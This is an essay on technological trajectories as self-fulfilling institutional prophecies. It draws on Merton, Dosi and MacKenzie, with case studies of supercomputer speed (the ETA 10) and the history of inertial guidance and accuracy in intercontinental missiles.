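# Technological trajectories as self-fulfilling institutional prophecies: missile accuracy, Moore's law and AI scaling

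## Technological trajectories, determinism and self-fulfilling prophecy

A technological trajectory is a persistent direction of improvement in a technology. One example is the increasing accuracy of long-range missiles during the Cold War. Around 1960, the designers of an American intercontinental missile expected half of its warheads to land within a mile or two of the target. By the late 1980s, designers expected half to land within about a hundred metres. Microchips followed a trajectory too. *Introductory essay*, by the sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), opens a collection on how societies shape technology and reports that the number of components on a state-of-the-art chip doubled every year at first and later about every eighteen months.

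The trends in missile accuracy and chip density both lasted for decades and were regular enough for people to plan around. Physics may have determined their course, or governments and firms may have kept paying for the next step, partly because they expected everyone else to do the same. Anyone who wants to slow or redirect such a trend needs to know how much each explanation accounts for. The same question now arises for artificial intelligence, whose measured abilities have also risen along fairly regular curves.

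### Technological determinism and social shaping

The idea that physics laid out the path is part of technological determinism, the wider view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society from outside. MacKenzie and Wajcman divide this view into a theory about technology and a theory about society, and they are much less critical of the theory about society.

MacKenzie and Wajcman conclude that technology matters to how people live together, as one cause among several. Their example is the historian Lynn White's account of the stirrup. A rider without stirrups who swung a sword too hard was liable to fall off. Stirrups fixed the rider to the horse and made mounted charges devastating, but armour, warhorses and years of training were expensive. White argued that Frankish society reorganized itself around a landed warrior class to pay for them, and that the stirrup thereby produced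 feudalism. But Anglo-Saxon England also had the stirrup, and no feudal system developed there before the Norman Conquest. Frankish feudalism depended on other conditions as well. Trade had declined, which left land as the only reliable source of wealth, and rulers could seize land and hand it out.

They reject the theory that machines change because science advances or because one machine leads to the next, and that society then copes with the results. Their objection is partly political, since people who believe that technology changes on its own will ask only how to adapt to it. They argue instead for social shaping, the view that economic, political and organizational choices help determine which technologies people develop and in what form.

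Both physics and society shape technology, as Thomas Edison's light bulb shows. Edison had to sell electric light for no more than gas light cost, and the copper in his wires was a large expense. A filament of resistance $R$ carrying a current $I$ gives off power $I^2R$, so a filament with four times the resistance delivers the same power with half the current, which allows thinner wires. Edison therefore searched for a high-resistance filament, mostly by trial and error. The physical laws he relied on hold in every society, but without gas companies to compete with, he would have had much less reason to want a high-resistance filament.

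### What the economists meant by a trajectory

The word "trajectory" entered this discussion through economists who were arguing against the standard neoclassical view, which is quite different from determinism. In that view, a firm chooses whichever production technique yields the most profit, so the market shapes technology. If wages rise, firms develop labour-saving techniques, and if fuel becomes more expensive, they develop fuel-saving ones.

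Nelson and Winter argued in *In search of useful theory of innovation* (1977), and again in their book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), that firms search close to what they already have, because they cannot survey techniques that nobody has invented yet or know in advance what an invention will earn. Firms use rules of thumb and stop when they find something good enough. A drug company looks for a compound that resembles its last success and works better. An aircraft designer changes a few elements of a plane that sold well and returns to the problems that the old design left unsolved. Each result becomes the starting point for the next search. Over years, these searches produce a direction that nobody planned as a whole, which Nelson and Winter called a "natural trajectory". One of their examples was the mechanization of work once done by hand.

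Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, gave the idea more structure. He saw two kinds of existing theory. "Demand-pull" theories treated progress as a choice among options already available, while "technology-push" theories left out economic activity. He borrowed the term "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who used it above all to mean a solved problem that later researchers take as their model. A technological paradigm combines a body of knowledge and a basic design with a shared sense of which improvements are worth trying. A trajectory is the progress that engineers make within a paradigm. For aircraft, one could measure that progress in speed, range and take-off weight.

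Twenty years later, Dosi, Orsenigo and Sylos Labini (2002), in *Technology and the Economy*, stated the claim in a testable form. If trajectories are real, the pattern of improvement should stay much the same under different market conditions, such as different relative prices, and should break mainly when the underlying knowledge changes. The most famous example, they wrote, is Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a chip.

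This seems right as a criticism of the clay picture. Rising fuel prices give designers a reason to want a better engine but don't make one possible. These economists were not simple determinists, either. Dosi and colleagues accept that military requirements shaped silicon microelectronics in its early years, and that firms, government agencies and individual inventors decide which of the possible paradigms anyone explores. But they write that an established paradigm then shapes both the rate and the direction of change, "in a first rough approximation, irrespectively of market inducements". This is plausible for direction, since engineers can learn from an existing aircraft what to improve next. It is doubtful for the rate, which depends on how many engineers somebody will hire to do the work, something they cannot learn from the aircraft.

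### Two meanings of "natural"

Some of the difficulty comes from the word "natural", which can describe either what people do as a matter of course or what nature produces. In the first sense, it is natural for a drug company to search near its last success. Nelson and Winter leaned towards this sense, but the image of a trajectory suggests the second.

A line of research needs constant effort, and it stops soon after people are no longer paid to do it. Some of Dosi's wording in 1982 invites a different reading, in which people choose a paradigm at the start and technical forces determine what follows. He wrote that a path, once selected and established, "shows a momentum of its own". On this reading, a technology resembles a thrown stone, whose landing place depends only on gravity and air resistance once it has left the hand. The comparison fails because a stone keeps moving without further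 pushing.

Studies of technology also use "momentum" more carefully. *Momentum*, a short explanation of the concept, describes how early technical choices shape an organization's culture and keep it from exploring alternatives. Changing course becomes expensive, so the path looks predetermined. Electricity companies kept building huge central power stations for reasons like these, even as small-scale generation proved efficient. Momentum in this sense consists of habits and sunk costs, which can be very hard to shift but belong to people and organizations.

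MacKenzie and Wajcman add that a paradigm is a resource that different people can use differently. American and Soviet missile designers both started from the German V-2 rocket but developed significantly different missiles. When designers in separate places extend a paradigm in the same way, that also needs explaining.

Industrial hydrogenation, which combines substances with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure over a catalyst, shows how natural a technological path can look from inside one firm. According to BASF's *1927 / Kohlehydrierung*, a page from the German chemical company's own history, large-scale synthesis of ammonia began in 1913 and of methanol, or wood alcohol, in 1923. Friedrich Bergius had meanwhile patented a way to turn coal into liquid fuel with high-pressure hydrogen. The BASF chemist Matthias Pier made the process work on an industrial scale, and in 1927 the first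 tank car of gasoline made from coal left the company's works at Leuna. By then BASF had merged with other firms to form IG Farben. Work on each product drew on experience with the one before, so the sequence from ammonia to methanol to gasoline looks like a trajectory in the full sense.

The American company Du Pont also took up synthetic ammonia and synthetic wood alcohol, but it did not go on to make gasoline as IG Farben did. MacKenzie and Wajcman take the comparison from a 1969 study of IG Farben by the historian Thomas Hughes, who found that social conditions inside and outside the firm affected every step. The most important condition was the German state's wish to do without foreign raw materials in wartime. Making gasoline later tied the firm ever more closely to the Nazi government, and twenty-three of its executives stood trial at Nuremberg.

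A comparison of two firms cannot isolate a cause. Abundant petroleum in the United States may alone explain Du Pont's decision. The Nazis cannot explain the first step in Germany, since the tank car left Leuna six years before they took power. But the chemistry was the same in both countries, so the decisive factor, whether American oil or German strategy, lay outside it.

### Conditional regularities and time trends

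Coal, hydrogen, heat, pressure and a suitable catalyst yield liquid fuel. This is a conditional regularity, meaning that the result follows if the inputs are supplied. It held equally for Du Pont and IG Farben, but it did not determine whether or when either firm would build a plant. A time trend, such as a doubling every two years, instead relates a result to the calendar.

People often mistake one for the other, because a conditional regularity turns into a time trend as soon as someone supplies the input on a schedule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the error $e$ of a missile falls with the square root of the engineering effort $x$ that goes into each new model:

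$$e = \frac{k}{\sqrt{x}}$$

Suppose that halving the error takes four times the effort, and that a government doubles its effort every three years. After six years it is spending four times as much and the error has halved; after twelve years the error is down to a quarter. Anyone who plots error against the date will see a smooth curve, with accuracy doubling every six years, and may well call it a law. If the government then freezes its spending, the curve goes flat at once, even though the relation between effort and error hasn't changed.

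The regularity has the general form $y = f(x)$, and the trend is $y(t) = f(x(t))$. The steadiness of the trend depends on both $f$, which may depend heavily on nature, and $x(t)$, which is what people put in over time. In real cases, $f$ also shifts as engineers learn. But learning takes people and money too, so explaining the trend still requires asking who supplied them and why they continued.

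A few trends continue without human effort, such as the return of Halley's comet about every 76 years. A steady trend in missiles or chips, however, means that many people kept providing money and labour at a steady rate. They might have done so partly because they expected the trend to continue.

### Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described how an expectation can help make itself come true. He began with a sentence by an older sociologist, W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." He illustrated it with an invented bank.

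In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, though like any bank it could not repay all its depositors on the same day. A false rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors believe the rumour and come on a Wednesday to withdraw their savings. Other people see the queue, become anxious and join it, and the longer queue alarms still more people. By the end of Thursday the bank really is insolvent, because it could repay its depositors only as long as enough of them believed it would.

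Merton does not dwell on this, but even a depositor who knows the rumour is false has good reason to join the queue once it is long enough, since the last in line may get nothing. The run can then continue even if not everyone believes the rumour, as long as each depositor expects the others to withdraw their money.

A self-fulfilling prophecy, in Merton's definition, starts as a false description of a situation and leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He argued that a prediction about human affairs becomes part of the situation, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet has no effect on its orbit. A "suicidal prophecy" does the reverse, changing people's behaviour so that the predicted event does not happen. Merton also gave the example of two nations that believe war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones of its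 own, their stocks of arms grow, and the expectation helps to cause the war.

According to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), later scholars rediscovered or renamed the idea several times. The philosopher Karl Popper called it the "Oedipus effect", and the sociologist Barry Barnes called it "bootstrapped induction".

Merton pointed out that the person who made the prophecy will cite the outcome as proof of having been right from the start. When a rumour causes a bank to fail, the failure looks like evidence that the rumour was true. An unbroken trend can mislead in the same way, because observers who see only the curve cannot tell whether it would have continued if nobody had expected it to.

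Merton thought that changing institutions could break such circles, but he had little faith in telling people the truth. About 635 American banks a year suspended operations during the 1920s, and about 2,276 a year in the period around the crash of 1929. In the twelve years after the government began to insure deposits and passed other banking laws, the average was 28. Insurance is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since many of the weakest banks had already failed. But it does remove the reason for a run, because insured depositors don't need to withdraw their money even if they believe a rumour that their bank is failing.

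Donald MacKenzie went on to argue that steady trends in technology persist partly because people expect them to. Merton's bank run is an imperfect model for this, because his prophecy starts out false and a forecast of better chips need not. Depositors can also ruin a bank just by asking for their money, while engineers who believe in next year's chip still have to build one that works. Their belief may bring in staff and funds, but sometimes the physics prevents them from succeeding anyway.

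## Supercomputer speed: the argument in its original form

MacKenzie's main example was supercomputers, the fastest computers of their day. Two American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, commissioned and paid for the early ones (Elzen and MacKenzie 2025, *The Seymour Cray Era of Supercomputers*). A few dozen weather agencies and research organizations also bought them. In *Economic and Sociological Explanations of Technological Change* (1992, reprinted in his 1996 book *Knowing Machines*), MacKenzie reported that from the mid-1960s to the early 1980s people in this small industry largely agreed on how fast their machines would improve. A typical estimate was a factor of ten every five years, or about 58 per cent a year. He thought this agreement was one reason speeds kept rising.

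### The design of the ETA 10

A supercomputer took years to develop, so its designers had to compete with machines that did not exist yet. They used the shared estimate to judge roughly how fast those machines would be.

Neil Lincoln, the chief architect of the ETA 10 supercomputer, described to MacKenzie how he had used such an estimate. The American computer maker Control Data had set up his employer, ETA Systems, in 1983 to build the successor to its Cyber 205. Lincoln first decided that the new machine had to be ten times as fast as the Cyber 205. He then asked a microchip expert how much faster the basic chips were likely to be, and the answer was about four times. That left a factor of $10/4 = 2.5$, which he planned to get by having several processors work at once.

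Lincoln used eight processors, although three might seem enough for a factor of 2.5. Extra processors help only with the part of a program that they can share out among themselves. The standard statement of this problem is Amdahl's law, which Bell (2014), in *Supercomputers*, a history by a veteran computer engineer, dates to 1965. If $N$ processors can share a fraction $p$ of the work and must do the rest one step at a time, the program runs faster by a factor of

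$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

A program can run 2.5 times as fast on three processors as on one if 90 per cent of its work can be shared among them. With eight processors, 69 per cent is enough.

The order of Lincoln's reasoning matters most for MacKenzie's argument. Lincoln started from the speed he needed and worked back to the design, rather than finding out what the chips allowed and then building the fastest machine he could. A disappointing forecast for chips would therefore have led him to rely more on the processors. If clock speed is a fair measure, the chips did fall short. Bondurant (2020), in *VHSIC and The First CMOS and Only Cryogenically Cooled Super Computer*, gives a clock speed of 50 megahertz for the Cyber 205 and 143 megahertz for the fastest ETA 10, a gain of 2.9 times. The processors then had to supply the remaining factor of 3.5.

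Lincoln gave his account in 1990, a year after Control Data had closed ETA Systems, and people tend to tidy up a long project when they look back on it. His colleague Tony Vacca, who was in charge of the machine's technology, gives a messier account in *Cryo CMOS and 40+ layer PC Boards*. He recalls that the team first worked with Motorola on a chip with 8,000 gates, or elementary logic circuits. The chip was meeting its specifications when Lincoln rejected it at lunch because it had too few gates, used too much power and made the processor too expensive. Lincoln wanted at least 15,000 gates per chip and refused to change the schedule.

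The team turned to CMOS, a type of circuit that manufacturers then used mainly for memory and for cheap, slow devices. A CMOS chip could hold many more gates, but it was at least five times too slow. Vacca's colleagues lowered some test circuits into a thermos jug of liquid nitrogen, expecting the silicon to shatter, and found that the circuits ran twice as fast and kept running for weeks. The team therefore immersed the processors of the fastest ETA 10 versions in liquid nitrogen.

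This supports MacKenzie on the main point, since a target fixed in advance led engineers to start a search they would hardly have begun otherwise. But Vacca doesn't mention a factor of ten. He says speed mattered because Seymour Cray, who had left Control Data to found Cray Research, was setting the milestones with his own machines. The two accounts are compatible if designers used the shared estimate to guess what Cray would do next.

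MacKenzie believed that the rest of the mainstream industry reasoned similarly, although he had not yet interviewed Cray or the Japanese designers. When faster components would provide the expected gain, designers kept the existing architecture, which lowered risk and avoided compatibility problems with older machines. They turned to parallel processing when components would not be fast enough.

### Why designers did not aim higher

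MacKenzie argued that the estimate also limited how fast a machine designers tried to build. A higher target meant a greater risk of failure, even for designers like Cray, who had a reputation for building the fastest machine they could. Control Data's STAR, an ancestor of the Cyber 205, reached its first customer in 1974, four years late by Bell's account. Cray's 8600 project had stalled by 1972, when he left the company.

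A higher target also meant a more expensive machine. Supercomputer buyers were rich, but they had a settled idea of what a machine could plausibly cost, and few cost more than \$20 million. Time's 1988 article *Fast and Smart* gives a similar range of \$5 million to \$25 million. Lincoln told MacKenzie that the basic pricing rule was to charge three times the manufacturing cost, so a machine priced at \$20 million could cost no more than about \$7 million to build. Managers stepped in if designers ignored such limits. Cray Research chairman John Rollwagen cancelled an ambitious project by the designer Steve Chen because the machine looked likely to be too expensive.

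In the economist Herbert Simon's terms, designers were "satisficing", or looking for something good enough, and they used the expected rate of progress to judge how fast was good enough. A designer who aimed for a threefold gain would lose to competitors, while one who aimed for a hundredfold gain would have trouble finding backers. But in 1956, before the industry had settled on an expected rate, IBM set out to build a machine more than a hundred times as fast as existing computers.

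The evidence that the estimate acted as a ceiling is weaker than the evidence that it pushed designers on. Rollwagen objected to the cost of Chen's machine and might have cancelled it regardless of expectations about speed. A better test would be a firm that could have afforded to build a faster machine, at acceptable risk, but held back because it considered a tenfold increase in speed enough. MacKenzie doesn't give an example.

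### From estimate to institution

In MacKenzie's argument, people in an industry come to share an estimate of how fast the technology will improve. Designers base their targets on it because they expect their competitors to meet it. The targets determine what engineers work on and what managers will pay for. If the resulting machines come close to the expected speed, everyone has more reason to trust the estimate and use it for the next machine. Firms also budget for continued progress, and people acquire an interest in keeping it going.

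For this to work, a designer only has to think that others will act on the estimate, even if he doesn't believe it himself. The depositor in Merton's bank run is in the same position.

Research budgets show how such a circle can produce a smooth curve. Cray Research spent 15 per cent of its revenue on research and development, and Time reported that supercomputer sales had been growing by 25 per cent a year or more. A firm that followed Cray's rule and grew with the market would have tripled its research spending every five years without anyone deciding to do so. Steadily growing input of this kind turns a conditional regularity into a time trend. That growth depended on customers continuing to buy, which they did partly because each new machine was much faster than the last.

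MacKenzie concluded that a technological trajectory is an institution, a pattern that lasts because people expect it to last, develop interests in it and build it into their calculations and routines. It can last even if it has no inner logic and is no better than the alternatives.

He took this idea of an institution from the sociologist Barry Barnes, whose article *Social Life as Bootstrapped Induction* (1983) treats self-fulfilling belief as the normal basis of social life. Induction means inferring the next case from past ones. I may accept a banknote today because shops have always accepted banknotes, but shopkeepers accepted them only because they made the same inference. The inference is "bootstrapped" because it helps produce its own evidence. It is also correct, since the note is money as long as people treat it as money.

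Earlier sociologists, Merton among them, tended to treat self-fulfilling prophecies as a pathology. Barnes applied the idea to all institutions, including power. A general can command an army largely because each soldier expects the others to obey.

An institution can also survive without being popular. Everyone involved in supercomputers wanted more speed, whereas many workers feared the mechanization of their jobs and some managers disliked its expense and disruption. Firms mechanized anyway because they assumed their competitors would, and that any firm that did not would go out of business. MacKenzie thought missile accuracy was a similar case, in which even opponents considered further improvement inevitable.

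Economists can make much the same point in terms of expectations. Paul David studied the QWERTY keyboard, which he considered inferior to its rivals. Typists want to learn the layout that offices will have, and offices want to buy the layout that typists will know, so a layout can win because people expect it to. Brian Arthur built models in which a technology with no clear advantage at the start becomes better than its rivals in practice because more people adopt it. MacKenzie noted that this work mostly concerned choices between competing techniques or standards. A trajectory is more fragile than a keyboard layout in one respect, because it requires a series of decisions. Typists keep a layout in use by not switching, but a supercomputer firm has to keep developing faster machines to stay on the curve.

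### The limits of the claim

MacKenzie did not think that belief was enough to make a prediction about technology come true. He wrote that many widely held predictions turn out to be false, that people can turn only some patterns of technological change into institutions, and that the material world partly determines which ones. Like the economists who had introduced the concept of technological trajectories, he held that neither markets nor societies can shape technology at will.

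He objected to the word "natural" because he feared it would discourage people from asking why a pattern persists. Economists and sociologists had written a great deal about the effects of ever cheaper microchips, but he could find almost no published research on what caused the improvement. After finishing his first draft, he discovered that Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of technology, had made essentially the same argument about chips in an unpublished 1989 paper.

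In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), his later book on financial markets, MacKenzie rejected the crude claim that any formula for pricing options would have come true if sufficiently authoritative people had adopted it. Likewise, belief could not have sustained just any rate of improvement in place of the factor of ten. If every designer in 1970 had expected a hundredfold gain every five years, most of the machines would probably have failed or cost too much to sell, and designers would have abandoned the expectation. An expectation of a twofold gain might have lasted longer, since designers could easily have met it, but only until one firm noticed that it could beat the others by building something faster. Belief could still help designers settle on one rate within the range that the available components and budgets allowed.

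### How much belief explains

The obvious objection is that supercomputer designers relied on progress they did not make. Vacca himself says that his team counted on Moore's law to give them the chips they needed, and that the supercomputer industry "could not drive such a large industry" as microchips. The ETA 10's chips came from Honeywell, which had developed the underlying technology under a Pentagon programme for military electronics. Bondurant, who worked for Honeywell at the time, puts that programme's funding at about \$918 million over ten years. This funding did not depend on anyone in the Pentagon believing in a tenfold gain for supercomputers.

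ETA Systems also pushed for a denser chip. Honeywell was working on one with 11,000 gates, but Vacca's team projected the trend forward and asked for 20,000, since they expected to lose some gates to the difficulties of layout. To get it, they agreed to pay for every wafer that Honeywell processed to specification, whether or not the chips on it worked. Their confidence in the trend led them to take on much of the risk of the next step. Whether such confidence also sustained progress in chips is a separate question.

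Faster circuits also account for only part of the rise in supercomputer speed. According to Bell, the Cray T90 of 1995 was about 64,000 times as fast as Control Data's 6600 of 1964, while clock speeds rose about fiftyfold in that era, which leaves a factor of nearly 1,300 to explain. The T90's 32 processors account for a factor of 32 at most. Most of the remaining factor of 40 presumably came from changes inside the processor that kept many calculations going at once. These were designers' choices, and Lincoln's story shows how an expected rate could influence them. But designers could build such elaborate processors only because each new generation of chips held more circuits, so the fiftyfold figure understates the chip makers' contribution.

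It is also unclear how well the machines kept to the expected rate. A tenfold gain every five years would have made the T90 about 1.6 million times as fast as the 6600. Bell's figure of 64,000 implies a sixfold gain every five years. He describes the growth as roughly 40 per cent a year or a hundredfold per decade, but 40 per cent a year compounds to only about 29-fold in a decade. His endpoints fit the lower rate much better. *The marketplace for high performance computers* (1999) does report an average gain of a hundredfold per decade, but over five decades and for peak speed, the most a machine could do in theory.

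If Bell's figures are the better guide, the industry kept aiming at a rate it did not reach. That would weaken the claim that results confirmed the estimate, though designers could still have taken their targets from it. If the five-decade average is the better guide, something besides the consensus must also have kept speeds rising, because the average includes years before the mid-1960s, when MacKenzie's evidence of a consensus begins, and years after the consensus had weakened.

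MacKenzie noticed that the rule of thumb was losing its influence in the 1990s, as the boundaries between types of computer blurred and military demand for traditional supercomputers fell. Progress then sped up. *Five Trends*, a set of slides on high-performance computing, reports that speeds grew by a factor of 1.82 a year, or about twentyfold every five years. The number of processors in a machine grew by a factor of 1.30 a year and the speed of each processor by a factor of 1.40. A simple explanation is that designers had begun to build supercomputers out of large numbers of ordinary microprocessors, which fits the prediction by Dosi and his colleagues that a trajectory breaks when the underlying knowledge changes. One could also take the faster growth as evidence that the old expectation had held designers back, though this explanation is less simple.

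Demand may also explain why supercomputers became faster. An article in Los Alamos Science (1983) argued that scientists needed more speed because they couldn't solve their equations any other way and had to test and improve each model repeatedly. The weapons laboratories would surely have wanted faster machines whatever the industry expected. But a scientist with such equations would have welcomed a hundredfold gain as well as a tenfold one, so demand explains the rise in speed much better than it explains the size of each step.

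Belief seems to have mattered most for the size of each increase in speed. Better chips and wealthy customers would probably have made supercomputers faster without any shared estimate, though perhaps less evenly. The estimate gave designers a common view of how large a gain to attempt and by when. A machine that met its target could still fail to sell. The ETA 10 ran, but its Unix operating system arrived late and Control Data was in financial trouble. The company closed ETA Systems in April 1989, after selling 27 machines, and its competitors went on building faster ones.

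## Intercontinental missile accuracy: how the trend was built

Donald MacKenzie's most detailed study of a technological trajectory concerns nuclear missiles. He presented it in a 1987 essay, *Missile Accuracy*, and then in a book, *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), for which he interviewed guidance engineers, military officers and former secretaries of defense. Only governments bought intercontinental missiles, so historians can more easily trace who paid for each improvement and why than they can for supercomputers. Much of the American work also came from one laboratory, which the engineer Charles Stark Draper ran at MIT.

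### How inertial guidance works

The engines of a long-range missile burn for a few minutes, and the warhead then coasts for about half an hour. Where it lands depends mainly on the missile's position, speed and direction when the engines stop. An inertial guidance system calculates all three by measuring the missile's accelerations, with no outside signal.

An accelerometer contains a small weight that tends to lag behind when the missile speeds up. The force needed to hold the weight in place gives the acceleration. Three accelerometers at right angles cover every direction. They must keep pointing the same way while the missile tilts over towards its target, so engineers mount them on a platform that can turn freely inside the missile. Fast-spinning wheels called gyroscopes sense any rotation of the platform, and small motors turn it back.

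A computer adds up the accelerations over time to get the velocity, and then adds up the velocities to get the position. Gravity complicates the sum because an accelerometer cannot detect it. In free fall the weight and its casing fall together, so the instrument reads zero even though the missile is accelerating towards the Earth. The computer therefore has to supply gravity from a mathematical model. If $\mathbf{f}$ is the accelerometer reading and $\mathbf{g}(\mathbf{x})$ is the calculated gravity at position $\mathbf{x}$, then

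$$\mathbf{v}(t) = \mathbf{v}_0 + \int_0^t \left[\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{g}(\mathbf{x})\right] dt', \qquad \mathbf{x}(t) = \mathbf{x}_0 + \int_0^t \mathbf{v}\, dt'$$

Gravity varies from place to place, so the computer uses each new position in the next step of the calculation. It stops the engines once the missile has the velocity that will carry the warhead to its target.

Small errors in speed cause large misses at intercontinental range. If the atmosphere and the Earth's rotation are ignored, a warhead travelling 10,000 kilometres, a quarter of the way round the world, starts coasting at about 7.2 kilometres per second. One extra metre per second carries it about six kilometres too far. To keep the miss below 100 metres, the guidance system must control the speed to within about two centimetres per second, or between two and three parts in a million.

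Gyroscopes cause a different error. No gyroscope is perfect, so the platform slowly drifts from its proper direction. At this range, a heading error of one degree puts the warhead 111 kilometres to one side. If the platform drifts by one degree an hour and the crew last aligned it an hour before launch, the warhead will miss by that distance. Even if they aligned it at the moment of launch, drift during a five-minute burn would cause a miss of between four and five kilometres.

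Engineers had to invent the steering method as well as the instruments. Force India's *How one man's vision and determination led to unexpected breakthrough*, an extract from Thomas Wildenberg's biography of Draper, describes how two mathematicians at the laboratory, Richard Battin and Hal Laning, approached the problem for Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile. They stored a planned trajectory in the missile and had the guidance system correct any departure from it. To keep the arithmetic manageable, they treated the corrections as proportional to the departures, but even this was hard with the analog computers of the mid-1950s.

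### Measuring accuracy

The usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half of the warheads are expected to land. If the misses follow a bell curve of the same width in every direction, the chance of landing within a distance $r$ of the target is

$$P(r) = 1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{(r/\text{CEP})^2}$$

About 6 per cent of warheads would then land more than twice the CEP away.

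A modest reduction in CEP makes a large difference against a missile silo, though destroying a city requires much less accuracy. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) considered a one-megaton warhead aimed at a silo built to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch. The warhead had less than a 50 per cent chance of destroying the silo with a CEP of 1,200 feet, and almost a 90 per cent chance with a CEP of 600 feet. Under the formula, if the warhead destroys any silo within a certain distance, halving the CEP raises the silo's chance of survival to the fourth power, so a 57 per cent chance falls to about 11 per cent. Getting the same result from a bigger explosion would take about eight times the yield, because the radius of destruction grows only with the cube root of yield.

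All CEP figures are estimates, and the Congressional Budget Office thought the uncertainty was considerable. Missile tests were too expensive to repeat many times. American crews also typically fired test missiles across the Pacific to Kwajalein in the Marshall Islands, but in a war the missiles would have flown over the Arctic, where the small variations in gravity are different.

The Air Force's first specification for Atlas, in 1951, called for a CEP of 1,500 feet. After hydrogen bombs became light enough for a missile to carry, a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann relaxed the requirement to five miles, because a bomb that powerful could miss by that much and still destroy a city. By 1960 designers were doing considerably better. *Range and Guidance Accuracy Capability of the Atlas Missile System*, a study from June of that year, compared two guidance systems at a range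 of 5,500 nautical miles. One was fully inertial, and the other also used radio corrections from a ground station that tracked the missile.

For later missiles, the enthusiasts' web page *Minuteman Missile Nuclear Warheads* gives a figure for the first warhead of the Minuteman III, deployed from 1970. A table by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2013) covers the missiles still in service that year.

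| Missile | Date of figure | CEP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, relaxed requirement | mid-1950s | 5 miles (about 8,000 m) | Force India |
| Atlas, radio-assisted guidance | 1960 | 0.44 nautical miles (about 810 m) | *Range and Guidance Accuracy Capability of the Atlas Missile System* |
| Atlas, inertial guidance | 1960 | 1.25 nautical miles (about 2,300 m) | *Range and Guidance Accuracy Capability of the Atlas Missile System* |
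| Minuteman III, first warhead | from 1970 | 900 feet (about 270 m) | *Minuteman Missile Nuclear Warheads* |
| MX | late 1980s | about 100 m | MacKenzie |
| Minuteman III, later warheads | 2013 | 100–200 m | NTI |
| Trident II, launched from submarines | 2013 | 91 m | NTI |

From the inertial Atlas to the MX, the expected error fell by a factor of about 23 in 27 years, or an average halving every six years. It shrank more than eightfold in the 1960s but less than threefold over the next seventeen years. The average halving time rises to nine years if we start from the radio-assisted Atlas instead. The sources differ too much to support a more precise rate, but they clearly show that accuracy improved.

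The Air Force began this trend by switching from radio-assisted guidance to inertial guidance, which was then less accurate. In 1960 its expected error was nearly three times as large. But an enemy might jam a radio signal or bomb the ground station, and a missile with inertial guidance needed neither after launch.

### An objection from physics

German engineers first tried to control a rocket by inertial means in 1934, according to *A History of Inertial Guidance*. Their wartime V-2 could hit a target the size of London from across the Channel. After the war, some American physicists doubted that inertial navigation could ever work over long distances. Their most prominent spokesman was George Gamow, who sat on an Air Force advisory panel on guidance.

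The objection drew on Einstein's work on gravity. Someone inside a closed box cannot distinguish gravity from acceleration with a single measurement. A plumb line in an accelerating aircraft hangs at a slant, and a navigator with no window cannot tell how much of the slant comes from the acceleration. The navigator needs the true vertical to work out the aircraft's position, because the direction of the vertical differs from place to place on the globe. An error of one degree in the vertical puts the position off by 60 nautical miles.

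Einstein's principle is correct, but it does not rule out inertial navigation, because the system has more to go on than a single measurement. It knows where the journey started, and it contains a model of the Earth's shape and gravity. It can therefore calculate how far round the globe the vehicle has travelled and turn the platform by the same angle to keep it level. The German engineer Max Schuler had shown in the 1920s that such a system behaves like a pendulum as long as the Earth's radius $R$. Its period is

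$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{R/g} \approx 84 \text{ minutes}$$

The vehicle's accelerations do not disturb a pendulum of this length, and an error in the vertical oscillates without growing. Keeping track of the vertical is easier for a land-based missile than for an aircraft, because the missile is stationary before launch, when a plumb line is reliable, and then flies under power for only a few minutes.

Draper dealt with the objection partly by calling a classified conference on the subject, according to *Inventing Accuracy* (Koch and Chanoch, 2011), a student paper on MacKenzie's book. He invited Gamow and the groups that the Air Force was already paying to develop such systems. Gamow stayed away, and the others took his absence as a concession. Koch and Chanoch conclude that Draper's word alone was enough to silence his critics. This seems too strong, since Draper also had a good answer to the physical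 argument and soon had equipment to show. In 1953 engineers at Convair, the company developing Atlas, were impressed by the performance of his airborne navigation system, SPIRE, though not by its size.

The remaining problem was the quality of the instruments. MacKenzie's 1987 essay cites a 1947 estimate that gyroscopes would have to become 100 to 1,000 times better.

### Reverse salients and the floated gyroscope

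Thomas Hughes, the historian who studied IG Farben, called a component like this a "reverse salient", a military term for a part of the front that has fallen behind the rest. He used it for the part of a technological system that holds back the whole. Engineers respond by restating the weakness as a "critical problem", one they think they can solve. In Edison's lighting system, the cost of copper wire was a reverse salient, and Edison restated it as the problem of finding a filament with high resistance.

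For inertial guidance, the reverse salient was gyroscope drift. Draper's critical problem was how to remove stray forces from inside the instrument. Duffy (1994), in *Charles Stark Draper*, a memoir by a colleague, explains how the laboratory went about it. In Draper's design of the 1940s, the spinning wheel sits in a sealed cylinder that floats in liquid inside a slightly larger case. The gap between them is a few thousandths of an inch. When the case turns at a rate $\omega$, the wheel exerts a twisting force, or torque, on the cylinder equal to $H\omega$, where $H$ is the wheel's angular momentum. The liquid resists this movement in proportion to its speed, so that

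$$c\,\frac{d\theta}{dt} = H\omega, \qquad \theta = \frac{H}{c}\int \omega\, dt$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle the cylinder has turned through and $c$ measures the liquid's resistance. The cylinder's angle thus indicates how far the case has turned. But any stray torque $\tau$ has the same effect as a real rotation at the rate $\tau/H$, so the platform's motors correct for a rotation that never happened, and the platform drifts.

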